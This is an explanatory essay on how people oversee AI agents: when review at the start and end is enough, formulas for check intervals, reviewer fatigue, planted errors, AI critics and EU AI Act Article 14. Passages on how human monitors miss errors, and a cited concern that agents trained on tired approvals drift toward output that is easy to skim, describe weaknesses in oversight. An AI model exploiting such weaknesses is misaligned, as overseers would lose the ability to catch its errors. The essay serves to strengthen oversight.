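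They also chose the runs so that 71 per cent were heading for failure. Suppose instead that an agent fails in 10 of 1,000 runs, and that a supervisor catches all ten but raises a false alarm in 12 per cent of the others, as two of the five supervisors did here. That would be about 119 false alarms. False alarms did almost no harm in the experiment, because the agent usually completed the task anyway. But if the supervisor sent each alarm to the manager as an approval request, about 12 out of every 13 requests would be needless, and she would have good reason to expect the next one to be needless.

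## When review at the start and the end is enough

If 12 of every 13 interruptions are needless, the manager may do better to leave the agent alone and look at what it delivers. That works for some tasks and not for others. Start-and-end review is enough when:

- she can specify the goal before the run;
- she can check the result at a lower cost than doing the work herself;
- harmful errors show in the result;
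- the agent does nothing irreversible before her last check;
- the agent can reach only what the task requires;
- she has the skill, time and authority to reject the work.

All six are matters of degree, and falling short on one is less serious when little is at stake. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses many of the same features to decide how closely to supervise a task. It draws mainly on research on human organisations, not experiments with agents, so the list is a well-informed guess about what matters.

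### What goes wrong when a condition is missing

Without a specified goal, the reviewer can compare the result only with her impression of what it should be. Even a mathematical proof doesn't help, because it shows only that a program meets its written specification. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test with 12 short programming problems, each with a sound proof package and a version with a planted defect. The proof software accepted all 24 packages. In some of the defective ones, the specification was too weak to rule out the defect. An AI auditor that looked for such gaps found 10 of the 12 defects and accepted all the sound packages, so a weak specification isn't always hard to spot. But the sample was small and the defects were artificial.

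Some goals are matters of taste. Designing a compelling logo, an example from Tomašev and colleagues, takes repeated feedback from a person. The manager could still review only at the start and end of each attempt, but she should expect several attempts.

Delegating a task gains little if checking the result takes as much effort as doing the work. A head teacher can confirm in minutes that a school timetable has no clashes, though it may have taken days to produce. But confirming that a search has missed nothing may require repeating it. Tomašev and colleagues propose delegating a task only if someone can verify its outcome precisely, and otherwise dividing it until each piece is verifiable. This is sensible, but somebody also has to check how the pieces fit together, which may be the hard part, because every piece can pass its check while the whole is wrong. For instance, the manager's two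 customer lists may each be correct, and the merged list may still count one firm twice.

Limiting the agent's access is the best protection against errors that don't change the result, such as using a colleague's password. An agent that has copies of the two lists and no internet connection can't put them in a public folder. If it had the manager's full access, she would have to inspect every system it could have changed.

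If an agent does something irreversible before the final check, the reviewer can find out what happened but can't undo it. Even a change that looks reversible, like an edit to a file or database, can be undone only with a correct earlier copy. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, studied this problem on supercomputers, where a program regularly saves its state so that it can restart after an error. If nobody notices the error at first, the latest saved state may contain it too.

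In one example from Aupy and colleagues, a ten-day calculation saved its state about every 100 minutes and kept the last three copies. The risk of discovering an error only after the last good copy was gone was about 1 in 2,600. When they assumed that saving was ten times faster, the most efficient interval fell below 35 minutes, and the risk rose to about 1 in 2 because the three copies covered a much shorter period. The manager should therefore keep the copy from her last thorough check, however many newer versions the agent saves.

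Whether review at the start and end is enough also depends on the reviewer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Agents can narrow the gap by freeing researchers' time and leaving detailed logs. They can also widen it by producing more work to review and by taking over the hands-on tasks through which people learn to recognise errors. Chan and colleagues point out that even a company with enough skilled reviewers may skip review because of cost or neglect. Review is also ineffective when the reviewer lacks the authority to reject the work. If the manager's boss has promised that the emails will go out on Friday whatever she finds, the result is effectively the same as if she had detected no errors.

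### The most that a final check can catch

Let $v$ be the share of the agent's errors that show in the result, and $d$ the share of those that the reviewer finds. A check at the end then catches

$$\text{share of errors caught} = v \times d$$

Suppose 80 per cent of the errors are visible to a reviewer. If she finds 39 per cent of these, the rate at which participants resolved silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, she catches 31 per cent of all errors. If she finds 90 per cent, she catches 72 per cent. However closely she looks, she can't catch more than 80 per cent, because the remaining errors aren't visible.

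The 39 per cent is probably too low for a typical mix of errors, since some are as obvious as 300 missing email addresses. The 80 per cent is invented, and the true figure will vary with the task and with what the reviewer looks at. If she reads the mail server's log as well as the list, she can see more of the errors, but the check takes longer.

The formula helps to decide what to improve. The reviewer who finds 39 per cent of the visible errors needs a better way of checking, because making every error visible would raise the share she catches only from 31 to 39 per cent. For the reviewer who finds 90 per cent, making every error visible would add 18 percentage points and perfect attention would add 8, so she would gain more from seeing the agent's logs than from trying harder.

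Counting errors can be misleading if the hidden ones do more harm. If each hidden error does ten times as much harm as a visible one, then out of 100 errors, the 80 visible ones do 80 units of harm and the 20 hidden ones do 200. The better reviewer catches 72 of the 100 errors but prevents only 72 of the 280 units of harm, or 26 per cent. Start-and-end review therefore needs the harmful errors to be visible, even if most errors already are.

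### How long an agent can work between checks

On a long run, the manager can add checks in the middle. Frequent checks take up her time, but with infrequent ones the agent may build on a mistake for hours. Computer operators faced a similar choice in the 1970s, when they saved long jobs at intervals so that a failure wouldn't force them to start again from the beginning. (In computing, "checkpoint" usually means such a save, not a review.) Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, published in 1974, gave a formula for the best interval. For an IBM computer whose jobs failed about once every 15 hours and took 15 seconds to save, the best interval was 21 minutes.

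The same formula can serve as an illustration of how often to check an agent. Suppose that the manager checks after every $T$ minutes of the agent's work, that each check costs $C$ minutes, and that the agent makes $\lambda$ errors per minute. The checks then cost $C/T$ minutes per minute of work. For now, assume that she finds every error at the next check. On average an error occurs halfway between two checks, so the agent wastes $T/2$ minutes building on it. The errors therefore cost $\lambda T/2$, and the total cost per minute is

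$$K(T)=\frac{C}{T}+\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where its derivative is zero:

$$-\frac{C}{T^2}+\frac{\lambda}{2}=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T=\sqrt{\frac{2C}{\lambda}}$$

If a check takes 10 minutes and the agent makes one error per 300 minutes, the best interval between checks is $\sqrt{2\times10\times300}$, or about 77 minutes. Checks and wasted work then each take up nearly 8 minutes per hour. The exact interval doesn't matter much, because checking twice as often or half as often raises the total time lost by only a quarter.

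By the same reasoning, review and wasted work total $C+\lambda W^2/2$ for a run of $W$ minutes with a single check at the end. A second check halfway through adds another $C$ and saves $\lambda W^2/4$ of wasted work, so it is worthwhile only if $W$ is greater than $2\sqrt{C/\lambda}$. With these numbers, start-and-end review gives the lowest total for runs of up to about 110 minutes.

Real reviewers miss errors, and each time they do, the agent builds on the error for another full interval. If the manager has a probability $d$ of finding an error at each check, she misses it $1/d-1$ times on average. The wasted time per error rises from $T/2$ to $T(1/d-1/2)$, and the best interval becomes

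$$T=\sqrt{\frac{C}{\lambda\left(\frac{1}{d}-\frac{1}{2}\right)}}$$

At a detection rate of 40 per cent, the best interval between checks is about 39 minutes. So a less reliable reviewer should check more often, but this only partly makes up for the errors she misses. Even at the best interval, checks and wasted work take up 31 minutes per hour, twice as much as if she caught every error.

### What the calculation leaves out

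The formula gives equal weight to a minute of the agent's time and a minute of the manager's. If the agent's time is worth only a tenth as much, the best interval between reviews rises from 77 minutes to 245, assuming reviews catch every error. The best interval is shorter when an error would harm customers, because the harm far outweighs the time needed to redo the work.

The formula also assumes that errors are rare within an interval. If the agent makes two errors before a check, the formula counts some of the wasted work twice. This is a minor problem here because, with one error per 300 minutes, only about 3 per cent of 77-minute intervals contain more than one error.

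Another assumption is that the manager's detection rate stays the same however often she checks, but the evidence on approval fatigue gives reason to doubt this. Suppose she finds 40 per cent of errors when checking every 77 minutes and is considering a 39-minute interval. If the extra checks reduce her attention enough to push her detection rate below about 29 per cent, the longer interval is better.

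A second check doesn't always give the reviewer a new chance to find the error, either. If she missed the swapped dates because she didn't know that the other firm writes the day first, she will probably miss them again an hour later.

The best interval also depends on how much work has to be redone after an error. Young assumed that operators notice a failure immediately and lose the work done since the last save, which is half an interval on average. The manager notices an error only at the next check, so the formula applies to her only if she can tell where the error began and keep the work done before it. Otherwise, the agent has to redo the whole interval. For this case, Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues derive $T=\sqrt{C/\lambda}$ in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, which gives about 55 minutes with the same numbers. A trace that shows where a mistake began is therefore useful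 even to someone who reads it only after finding a problem.

Engineers have also studied more realistic versions of the problem. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* balances the cost of checks against the loss from an undetected failure, and *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* deals with inspections that can miss a failure. Both concern systems that fail at random, so their solutions don't account for a reviewer who tires of checking.

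### What error rate to assume

The formula assumes a constant error rate throughout a run. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes this for the tasks METR uses to test AI models. If every minute of work, again measured in human working time, carries the same risk, an agent's chance of success falls with the length of the task just as a radioactive atom's chance of surviving falls with time. An agent that makes one error per 300 minutes would complete half of the tasks that take a person about three and a half hours.

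METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the task length at which an agent succeeded 80 per cent of the time was only a quarter to a sixth of the length at which it succeeded half the time. If agents failed at a constant rate throughout a task, the fraction would be about a third, so they failed on fairly short tasks more often than that rate would predict.

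One possible explanation is that the risk falls as a run goes on. Ord, who proposed the constant rate, now thinks it does. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's success curves can't establish this, because they mix tasks of different difficulty. If half of the tasks carried a constant risk of one error per hour and the other half one error per ten hours, agents would fail on 36 per cent of the tasks in the first hour and on 25 per cent of the remaining ones in the second. The risk would appear to fall because most of the remaining tasks were easy ones, even though it stayed constant within each task.

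Zhao avoids this problem by comparing repeated runs of the same task. If each task has its own constant risk of failure, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. Two successes should be less likely than that if the risk falls during a run, and more likely if it rises. In METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling risk. For five leading models in an earlier release of the data, the comparison suggested a rising risk. The results for the later release depend on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also warns that the same pattern could appear if human time is only a loose measure of a task's difficulty.

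The manager should check more often towards the end of a run if the risk rises during the run, and less often if it falls. When nobody knows which is true, equal intervals are reasonable. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues recommend them as a practical rule for computers whose failure rate declines, even though they aren't strictly optimal in that case.

The error rate also depends on the type of work. METR found that agents struggled with tasks that lacked clear feedback or required them to seek out information. The manager's email task partly fits this description, because the agent gets no feedback when it misreads a date.

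### How often long tasks need help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines real tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. Over the six months before September 2026, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

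In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't require the system to work alone, so a system could meet it even if people intervened often.

OpenAI reasonably concludes that agents still need substantial human steering, especially on complex tasks, but the figure doesn't show how many tasks would have failed without help. A researcher who changed her mind about a chart may count the same as one who stopped an agent from ruining an experiment. The figure also leaves out failed tasks, some of which an intervention might have saved. Nearly half of the successful tasks may have needed no intervention, so review at the start and end can work even for tasks that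 would take a person several hours.

Suppose, as a rough estimate, that every intervention corrected one error, that errors arrived at a constant rate, and that each task would have taken a person six hours. If more than half of the tasks needed a correction, the agents made at least one error for every 520 minutes the work would have taken a person. If each check takes 10 minutes, the best interval between checks would be about 100 minutes of such work or less. An agent may do that much in a few minutes, so the manager should time her checks by how much work the agent has done rather than by the clock.

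### Three tasks

The table applies the six conditions to a small program, a summary of research literature, and the manager's customer emails.

| Condition | Contained program with strong tests | Literature summary | Customer emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal specified in advance | Yes, mostly through the tests | Partly, since relevance is a matter of judgement | Mostly, but exceptions may emerge later |
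| Checking costs less than doing | Yes | Yes for what the summary contains, no for what it omits | Yes |
| Harmful errors show in the result | Mostly | Misreported studies do, missing ones don't | Only some |
| Nothing irreversible before the last check | Yes | Yes | No, if the same run sends the emails |
| Confined access | Yes | Yes, if the agent can only search and read | No, if it can use the whole mailbox |
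| Capable reviewer | Someone who can judge the tests | Someone who knows the field | The manager, if she has time and can delay the emails |

#### A contained program

Start-and-end review suits the program best because the agent works in its own folder without internet access, and nobody uses the program until it has passed. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes an error that a reviewer could easily miss but that the project's official test caught. A coding agent had written a line that checks whether a value is in the pair True and False. Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the program still accepted 1 when it should have rejected it.

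The reviewer's effort is therefore best spent at the start, on deciding what the tests must cover. Someone other than the agent should write the tests, and they should be stored where the agent can't edit them. Automated tests can also run during the task without tiring anyone. If a test takes one minute instead of ten, the formula gives an interval of about 24 minutes instead of 77. Using the program later to change live customer data is a new task with its own irreversible step, and passing the tests in a closed folder isn't enough to approve it.

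#### A literature summary

A summary does no harm until somebody relies on it, and the reader can check any statement in it against the study it cites. If the agent misreported three of 20 studies, a reader who checks five at random has a 60 per cent chance of catching at least one. Checking all 20 would be better, but may take most of the time the agent saved.

Missing studies are a harder problem. Tomašev and colleagues give open-ended research as an example of work that is difficult to verify. Before the task starts, the reader can list ten studies she already knows, as with the customers who must be on the manager's list. If the summary includes only seven of them, the agent has probably missed about 30 per cent of the literature, and perhaps more, since the studies she knows are likely to be the famous ones.

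Start-and-end review is enough if she will use the summary to find a few good papers to read. If a missing study could change a medical treatment, someone should also review the list of included and excluded studies before the agent begins to write.

#### The customer emails

Start-and-end review is enough for the email task only if merging and sending are separate tasks and the emails go to exactly the customers the manager approved. An ordinary mail program can send them from the approved file, so the agent makes no decisions after her check and doesn't need access to her mailbox.

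She can limit the remaining risk by sending a small first batch. If 5 per cent of the customers on the list shouldn't be there, a batch of 20 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of them. She will find out only if one of them complains, after the wrong email has been sent. Customers missing from the list won't complain about a reminder they never got, so she still has to count the November contracts first.

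## Ways to keep reviewers alert and to test whether they are

A manager who counts the November contracts in the original files will notice the swapped dates, but only if she still does the count on the fortieth list. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people keep this up. They argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities it requires: "oversight degrades the overseer." The user loses practice, as Bainbridge's plant operators did, and gets used to accepting what the agent offers.

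Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the damage could make itself worse. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If a tired manager approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer counts this as a success, training will favour plans that are easy to skim. They present this as a risk and give no case of it happening. Much of their evidence on declining skills comes from people who use AI for tasks such as writing essays, so it applies only indirectly to reviewers of agents.

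Their remedies fall into six groups. The last column of the table gives the closest evidence from work with AI agents or their plans.

| Group | Examples | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording one's own view first, answering questions about assumptions | Prompts about AI plans did not significantly beat a plain button |
| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do alone, review in batches, automatic pre-checks | An AI classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did |
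| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review time and overrides, planted errors, audits | Planted errors have served to measure detection, not to sustain it |
| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI, practice in critical reading | Detection rose after feedback, but without a comparison group |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation, shifts | Untested proposals |
| Role design | Expert reviewers who gain nothing from approving | Skilled programmers found more silent defects; the rest is untested |

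Mitchell and colleagues say two of the monitoring ideas are their own, and neither has been tested yet. One is to track whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise. The other is to track whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires.

### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

The best-known evidence for strategic friction comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). In the study, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but in a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates.

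Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had one of three versions of a cognitive forcing function. They either gave their own answer first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. Results for the three versions did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing function |
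|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. The forcing functions also did not improve overall performance. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72 per cent of the time with a plain explanation and 67 per cent with a forcing function. People seem to have become more willing to overrule the AI in general, which helped when it was wrong and hurt a little when it was right.

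The study offers mixed evidence for a second finding that researchers often cite it for, that people dislike the designs that help them most. Participants found the forcing functions significantly more complex, but their trust in the AI and their wish to use the system again did not differ significantly from those of people given plain explanations. Buçinca and colleagues also report that people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than those who don't on the complete task of choosing both ingredients, but both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the carbohydrates alone.

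The experiment took 15 minutes, so it can't show whether a 30-second wait still makes people think after a month, or whether they start spending it on their phones. Ghosh and colleagues tried forcing functions on AI plans and found no significant improvement over a simple button. Answering first is also harder with an agent, because the manager can't merge two customer lists in her head the way anyone can guess which ingredient has the most carbohydrates. But she can take a few minutes to count the November contracts and write down how many she expects before she opens the agent's list.

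### Planted errors

Airports routinely test baggage screeners, who look for something rare, by planting fake threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that projects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners see threats more often and get regular feedback, and the airport can record how many they find. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

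The evidence that planted threats keep screeners alert is mostly indirect. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and feedback can improve motivation, so planted threats should help. Riz à Porta and colleagues studied how realistic the planted images were but did not test whether they helped screeners find more real weapons.

The miss rates from Wolfe's experiment with tools in luggage-like images give a rough idea of the possible benefit. Suppose an agent makes errors in 10 of 1,000 lists, and someone plants errors in 90 others. One list in ten now contains an error. If reviewers behaved like Wolfe's participants, their miss rate would fall from 30 to 16 per cent, and they would miss one or two of the real errors instead of three. That is a small benefit for the work of inventing 90 errors and removing them before the emails go out. Reviewers who expect more errors would probably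 also reject more correct lists.

Planted errors may be more useful for measuring detection. Suppose a reviewer finds 12 of 20. Her estimated detection rate $\hat d$ is 60 per cent, but with only 20 errors the estimate is rough. The Wilson formula gives a 95 per cent interval for it:

$$\frac{\hat d+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat d(1-\hat d)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat d=0.6$, $n=20$ and $z=1.96$, the interval runs from 39 to 78 per cent. If an employer requires reviewers to find at least 12 of the 20 planted errors, a reviewer who really finds only half of all errors would pass a quarter of the time, and one who finds 70 per cent would fail one time in nine. Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points either way takes around 90 planted errors per person.

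A group's detection rate is easier to measure than an individual reviewer's. Anthropic showed each of its 1,053 testers a single dangerous command and estimated the group's detection rate at 13.6 per cent, give or take about two percentage points, but learned almost nothing about any one tester.

All this assumes that planted errors resemble real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from a European airport. The screeners judged that 34 per cent had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 per cent for loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for bags. A screener who learns to recognise such images can score well without being good at finding weapons. However, the screeners in the study had just had an hour's lesson on these flaws, so they probably noticed more of them than they would at work.

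Planted errors can also be too hard to find. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to hide bugs in programs ChatGPT had written. The contractors were supposed to check that an AI reviewer missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The resulting bugs were harder to find and on average more serious than the natural bugs in the study. But the natural bugs were an easy set, because a person had already found every one of them. Nobody has a list of the natural errors that everyone missed, so it is hard to plant errors that resemble them.

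Some consultants recommend the practice for AI agents anyway. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Leigh Coney suggests that banks put occasional errors into AI output and share the results anonymously with the whole team. He offers this as advice and reports no trial of it. The silent-defect experiment gives it some support, since participants did better after seeing what they had missed.

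### A second reviewer

Two reviewers tend to miss the same errors, because an error that one person overlooks is likely to be a hard one that the next person will probably overlook too. If their misses were unrelated, two reviewers who each find 60 per cent of errors would together find 84 per cent ($1-0.4^2$), but they will usually find fewer.

Two of the silent defects from the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues show how much this matters. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund error, and only one of 12 fixed the error in the class timetable. That is an average of 42 per cent, so two reviewers with unrelated misses would catch 66 per cent. In fact, a pair would catch about 94 per cent of errors like the first but only 16 per cent of errors like the second, which averages 55 per cent. The general rule is

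$$P(\text{both miss})=(1-\bar d)^2+\mathrm{Var}(d)$$

where $\bar d$ is the average detection rate and $\mathrm{Var}(d)$ measures how much that rate varies from one error to another. The more the errors differ in difficulty, the less a second reviewer of the same kind adds.

A colleague who, like the manager, assumes the month comes first won't notice the swapped dates, but someone from the firm the manager's company bought would spot them at once. It may be worth choosing a second reviewer for what they know, even if they are less careful.

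The two reviewers can also read the files in opposite orders, which adds no work. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, 61 per cent of people found the missing discount level when it was in the first file and 36 per cent when it was in the last. If two people both read from the top, the chance that at least one catches it in the last file is about 59 per cent. If one starts at the bottom, the chance rises to about 75 per cent. These estimates assume that the reviewers' misses are otherwise unrelated, so the true figures would be lower.

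McAleese and colleagues found that when one contractor had rated an answer from ChatGPT's training data "flawless", a second contractor found a serious problem only 6 per cent of the time. The first contractors may have been right about nearly all the other answers, or both contractors may have missed the same problems. Either way, the second review has to be paid for. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave American Banker the example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours checking them. A second reviewer would double those hours, so it makes sense to reserve one for work where an error would be expensive.

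### Audits, rotation and breaks

In an audit, someone takes a random sample of accepted work and reviews it again with more time. Audits look for real errors, so they avoid the problem of realism, but they are slow to find errors that are rare. If 1 per cent of accepted lists are wrong, an audit of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of including none of them. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies review past work in this way to assess how well their oversight worked, and rate this the most laborious of the oversight measures they discuss. They also note that little data exists on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI.

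An audit can also be used to estimate how many errors nobody found. Suppose the manager found 12 wrong entries in a batch of lists, and an auditor who hasn't seen her notes finds 10, including eight that the manager also found. The auditor caught eight of the manager's 12, so her detection rate is about two thirds. If the 10 errors she found are two thirds of the total, there are about 15. Together they found 14 different errors, so about one remains. The estimate is too low if both tend to miss the same errors, and it leaves out errors that neither could recognise, such as the swapped dates.

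Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks and rotation, and Coney suggests passing AI reviews between teams and appointing a weekly "AI skeptic". None of them reports a measured effect on people who review agents' work, so the support for these measures comes from what is known about attention in general. A break may help a tired manager, but she will come back with the same reasons to trust the agent. Breaks every hour or two might also come too late, because the reviewers in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues were already finding fewer bugs by the fifth short file.

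Rotation brings in someone who hasn't seen 40 good lists in a row. But the new reviewer doesn't know the customers, and reviewers need to be familiar with the work to notice that something is missing. Mitchell and colleagues mention another kind of rotation that avoids this problem, in which people alternate between doing a task with AI and without it. For example, the manager could merge every tenth list herself. She would lose the time the agent saves on that list, but she would keep dealing with the date formats.

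### Help from AI critics

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, so it could point out likely errors to a human reviewer. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques of code. They compared it with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs planted in the code, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist and made more trivial complaints.

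Contractors who started from a CriticGPT critique wrote more comprehensive reviews than those who worked alone. They found about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself and made fewer false complaints. They often deleted its comments and less often added new ones, so they contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

In another test, contractors reread answers that an earlier contractor had called flawless, and found a serious problem in 24 per cent of them when they had a critique, compared with 6 per cent when they didn't. But the 24 per cent covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so the comparison exaggerates how much the critique helped. The study also used short pieces of code, and the AI critics it tested are now two years old.

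Critiques can draw reviewers' attention away from the rest of the work. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an AI-written review. Those given the AI review concentrated on the places it flagged. They found more minor problems but did not find more of the serious ones, took just as long, and were no more confident.

The gain and the loss can cancel out. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 60 per cent of errors. The AI flags 40 per cent of them, and with its help she finds 90 per cent of those. If she finds only 40 per cent of the rest, because she checks unflagged work less carefully, her total is still 60 per cent. The manager could avoid some of this by reading the list herself before she opens the AI's comments.

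More recent studies find that AI help improves human judgement mainly when the AI is right. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged sentences with the help of a model. When the model was wrong, people who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning did significantly worse than people who had no help.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested more than 420 online participants on questions about facts, long texts, specialist knowledge and deception. For the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed participants the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's own 37.7 per cent. The gain was 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but the 5.3-point gain when it was wrong was not statistically significant,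 so participants had mostly learned to copy its correct answers.

Xu and colleagues also examined how much people could in principle improve the AI's accuracy. The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9 per cent of the items, so someone who knew exactly when to prefer the human answer could have raised accuracy from 68.9 to almost 78 per cent. Choosing between the two answers by confidence reached only 69.3 per cent, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The participants had no special knowledge of the questions, so a manager who knows her customers should be able to correct the AI more often.

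There is even less evidence about reviewing agents. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a checklist that imitated AI help. People who used it found errors faster but did not find more of them, and they were more confident in their wrong answers.

*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes a tool that uses a developer's conversation with the agent to infer what the developer wanted. It then measures how far the code departs from that intent and ranks the parts that most need human review. Its measurements closely matched human annotators' judgments, but the evaluations did not test whether reviewers who use the tool catch more bugs.

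AI reviewers are not yet good enough to replace human ones on real software projects. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) reports that existing review agents together find around 40 per cent of the issues that human reviewers identified, and raise many false alarms. That figure somewhat understates the agents' ability, since it doesn't count real problems that the human reviewers missed.

### Three objections

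Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections to their argument. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and the user has to follow its plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

The silent-defect experiment suggests that both sides are partly right, because participants improved after feedback but experience with AI agents made no difference. Regular users rarely learn what they have missed, so they have little to adapt to.

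A second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but point out that an explanation can be wrong or make people trust a wrong answer more, and that no interface can fix an exhausting workload. The results on AI assistance support their point about explanations. Their claim about workload is plausible, but there is even less evidence for the organisational remedies they prefer than for the tools.

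Mitchell and colleagues disagree with those who expect human oversight to become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned with what people want. They argue that nobody has demonstrated such systems, that regulations require oversight now, and that no agent can be perfect for everyone because users' needs conflict. They also warn against relying on training based on human ratings, because people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers.

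This reply answers the claim that oversight will soon be pointless, but not the more modest point that an agent with fewer errors needs less checking. If the manager's agent gets one list in 10,000 wrong, her company might do better to replace routine checks with audits.

### How measures of review quality can mislead

To know whether any of these remedies works, an employer has to measure the quality of reviews. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that shrink while approval rates stay the same, or for reviewers who disagree with the agent less and less. They also warn that such data can end up in performance evaluations, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to score well on it (Goodhart's law).

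| Measure | How it can mislead | How a reviewer can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | It changes when the agent's work gets better or worse | Reject a few pieces of work unread |
| Review time | Experienced reviewers may be fast, and confused ones slow | Leave the work open on the screen |
| Overrides | Wrong corrections count as much as right ones | Make trivial changes |
| Planted errors caught | They may be easier or harder than real errors | Learn to recognise them, or reject everything |

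Coney also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are before and after a check. High confidence with low accuracy would indicate a problem, but the employer must know their accuracy from another source. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who had accepted plausible output without a thorough check recognised the lapse only later.

Planted errors are the best place to start because they are the only measure in the table with a known right answer. The employer also has to check some of the reviewers' rejections, or reviewers could score well by rejecting everything. If the manager catches 12 of 20 planted errors and wrongly rejects 5 of 50 correct lists, her detection rate is 60 per cent, her false-alarm rate is 10 per cent, and her $d'$ is about 1.5. If she later catches 16 of the 20 but wrongly rejects 13 of the 50, she has become more willing to reject lists but no better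 at telling wrong ones from correct ones, and her $d'$ is still about 1.5.

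## What law and employers ask of the reviewer

Many baggage screeners in the EU have to retrain if they find too few planted threats. The EU's AI Act lists in Article 14 what people who oversee AI systems must be able to do, but it sets no minimum for how well they must do it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The article covers only high-risk AI systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. It would cover an agent that sorts job applications, but probably not one that handles the manager's customer emails.

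According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively "during the period in which they are in use." The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, has to enable the overseer to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
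- remain aware of automation bias, which the article defines as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on the system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The provider must do this "as appropriate and proportionate", so the requirements grow with the system's risks and autonomy. Under Article 26 of the Act, the organisation using the system (the deployer) must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

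The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where many such systems are likely to operate.

None of these rules apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, the start date is 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for existing systems.

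### Could start-and-end review satisfy it?

Article 14 doesn't mention plans, runs or final checks, so whether checking at the start and end of a task is enough depends on how one reads "during the period in which they are in use". On a strict reading, someone must be able to oversee the agent at every moment of a run. On a looser reading, the period is the months or years in which the organisation uses the system, so a recruiter who reviews each result is overseeing it throughout. Even on the strict reading, a person must be able to intervene but doesn't have to watch continuously.

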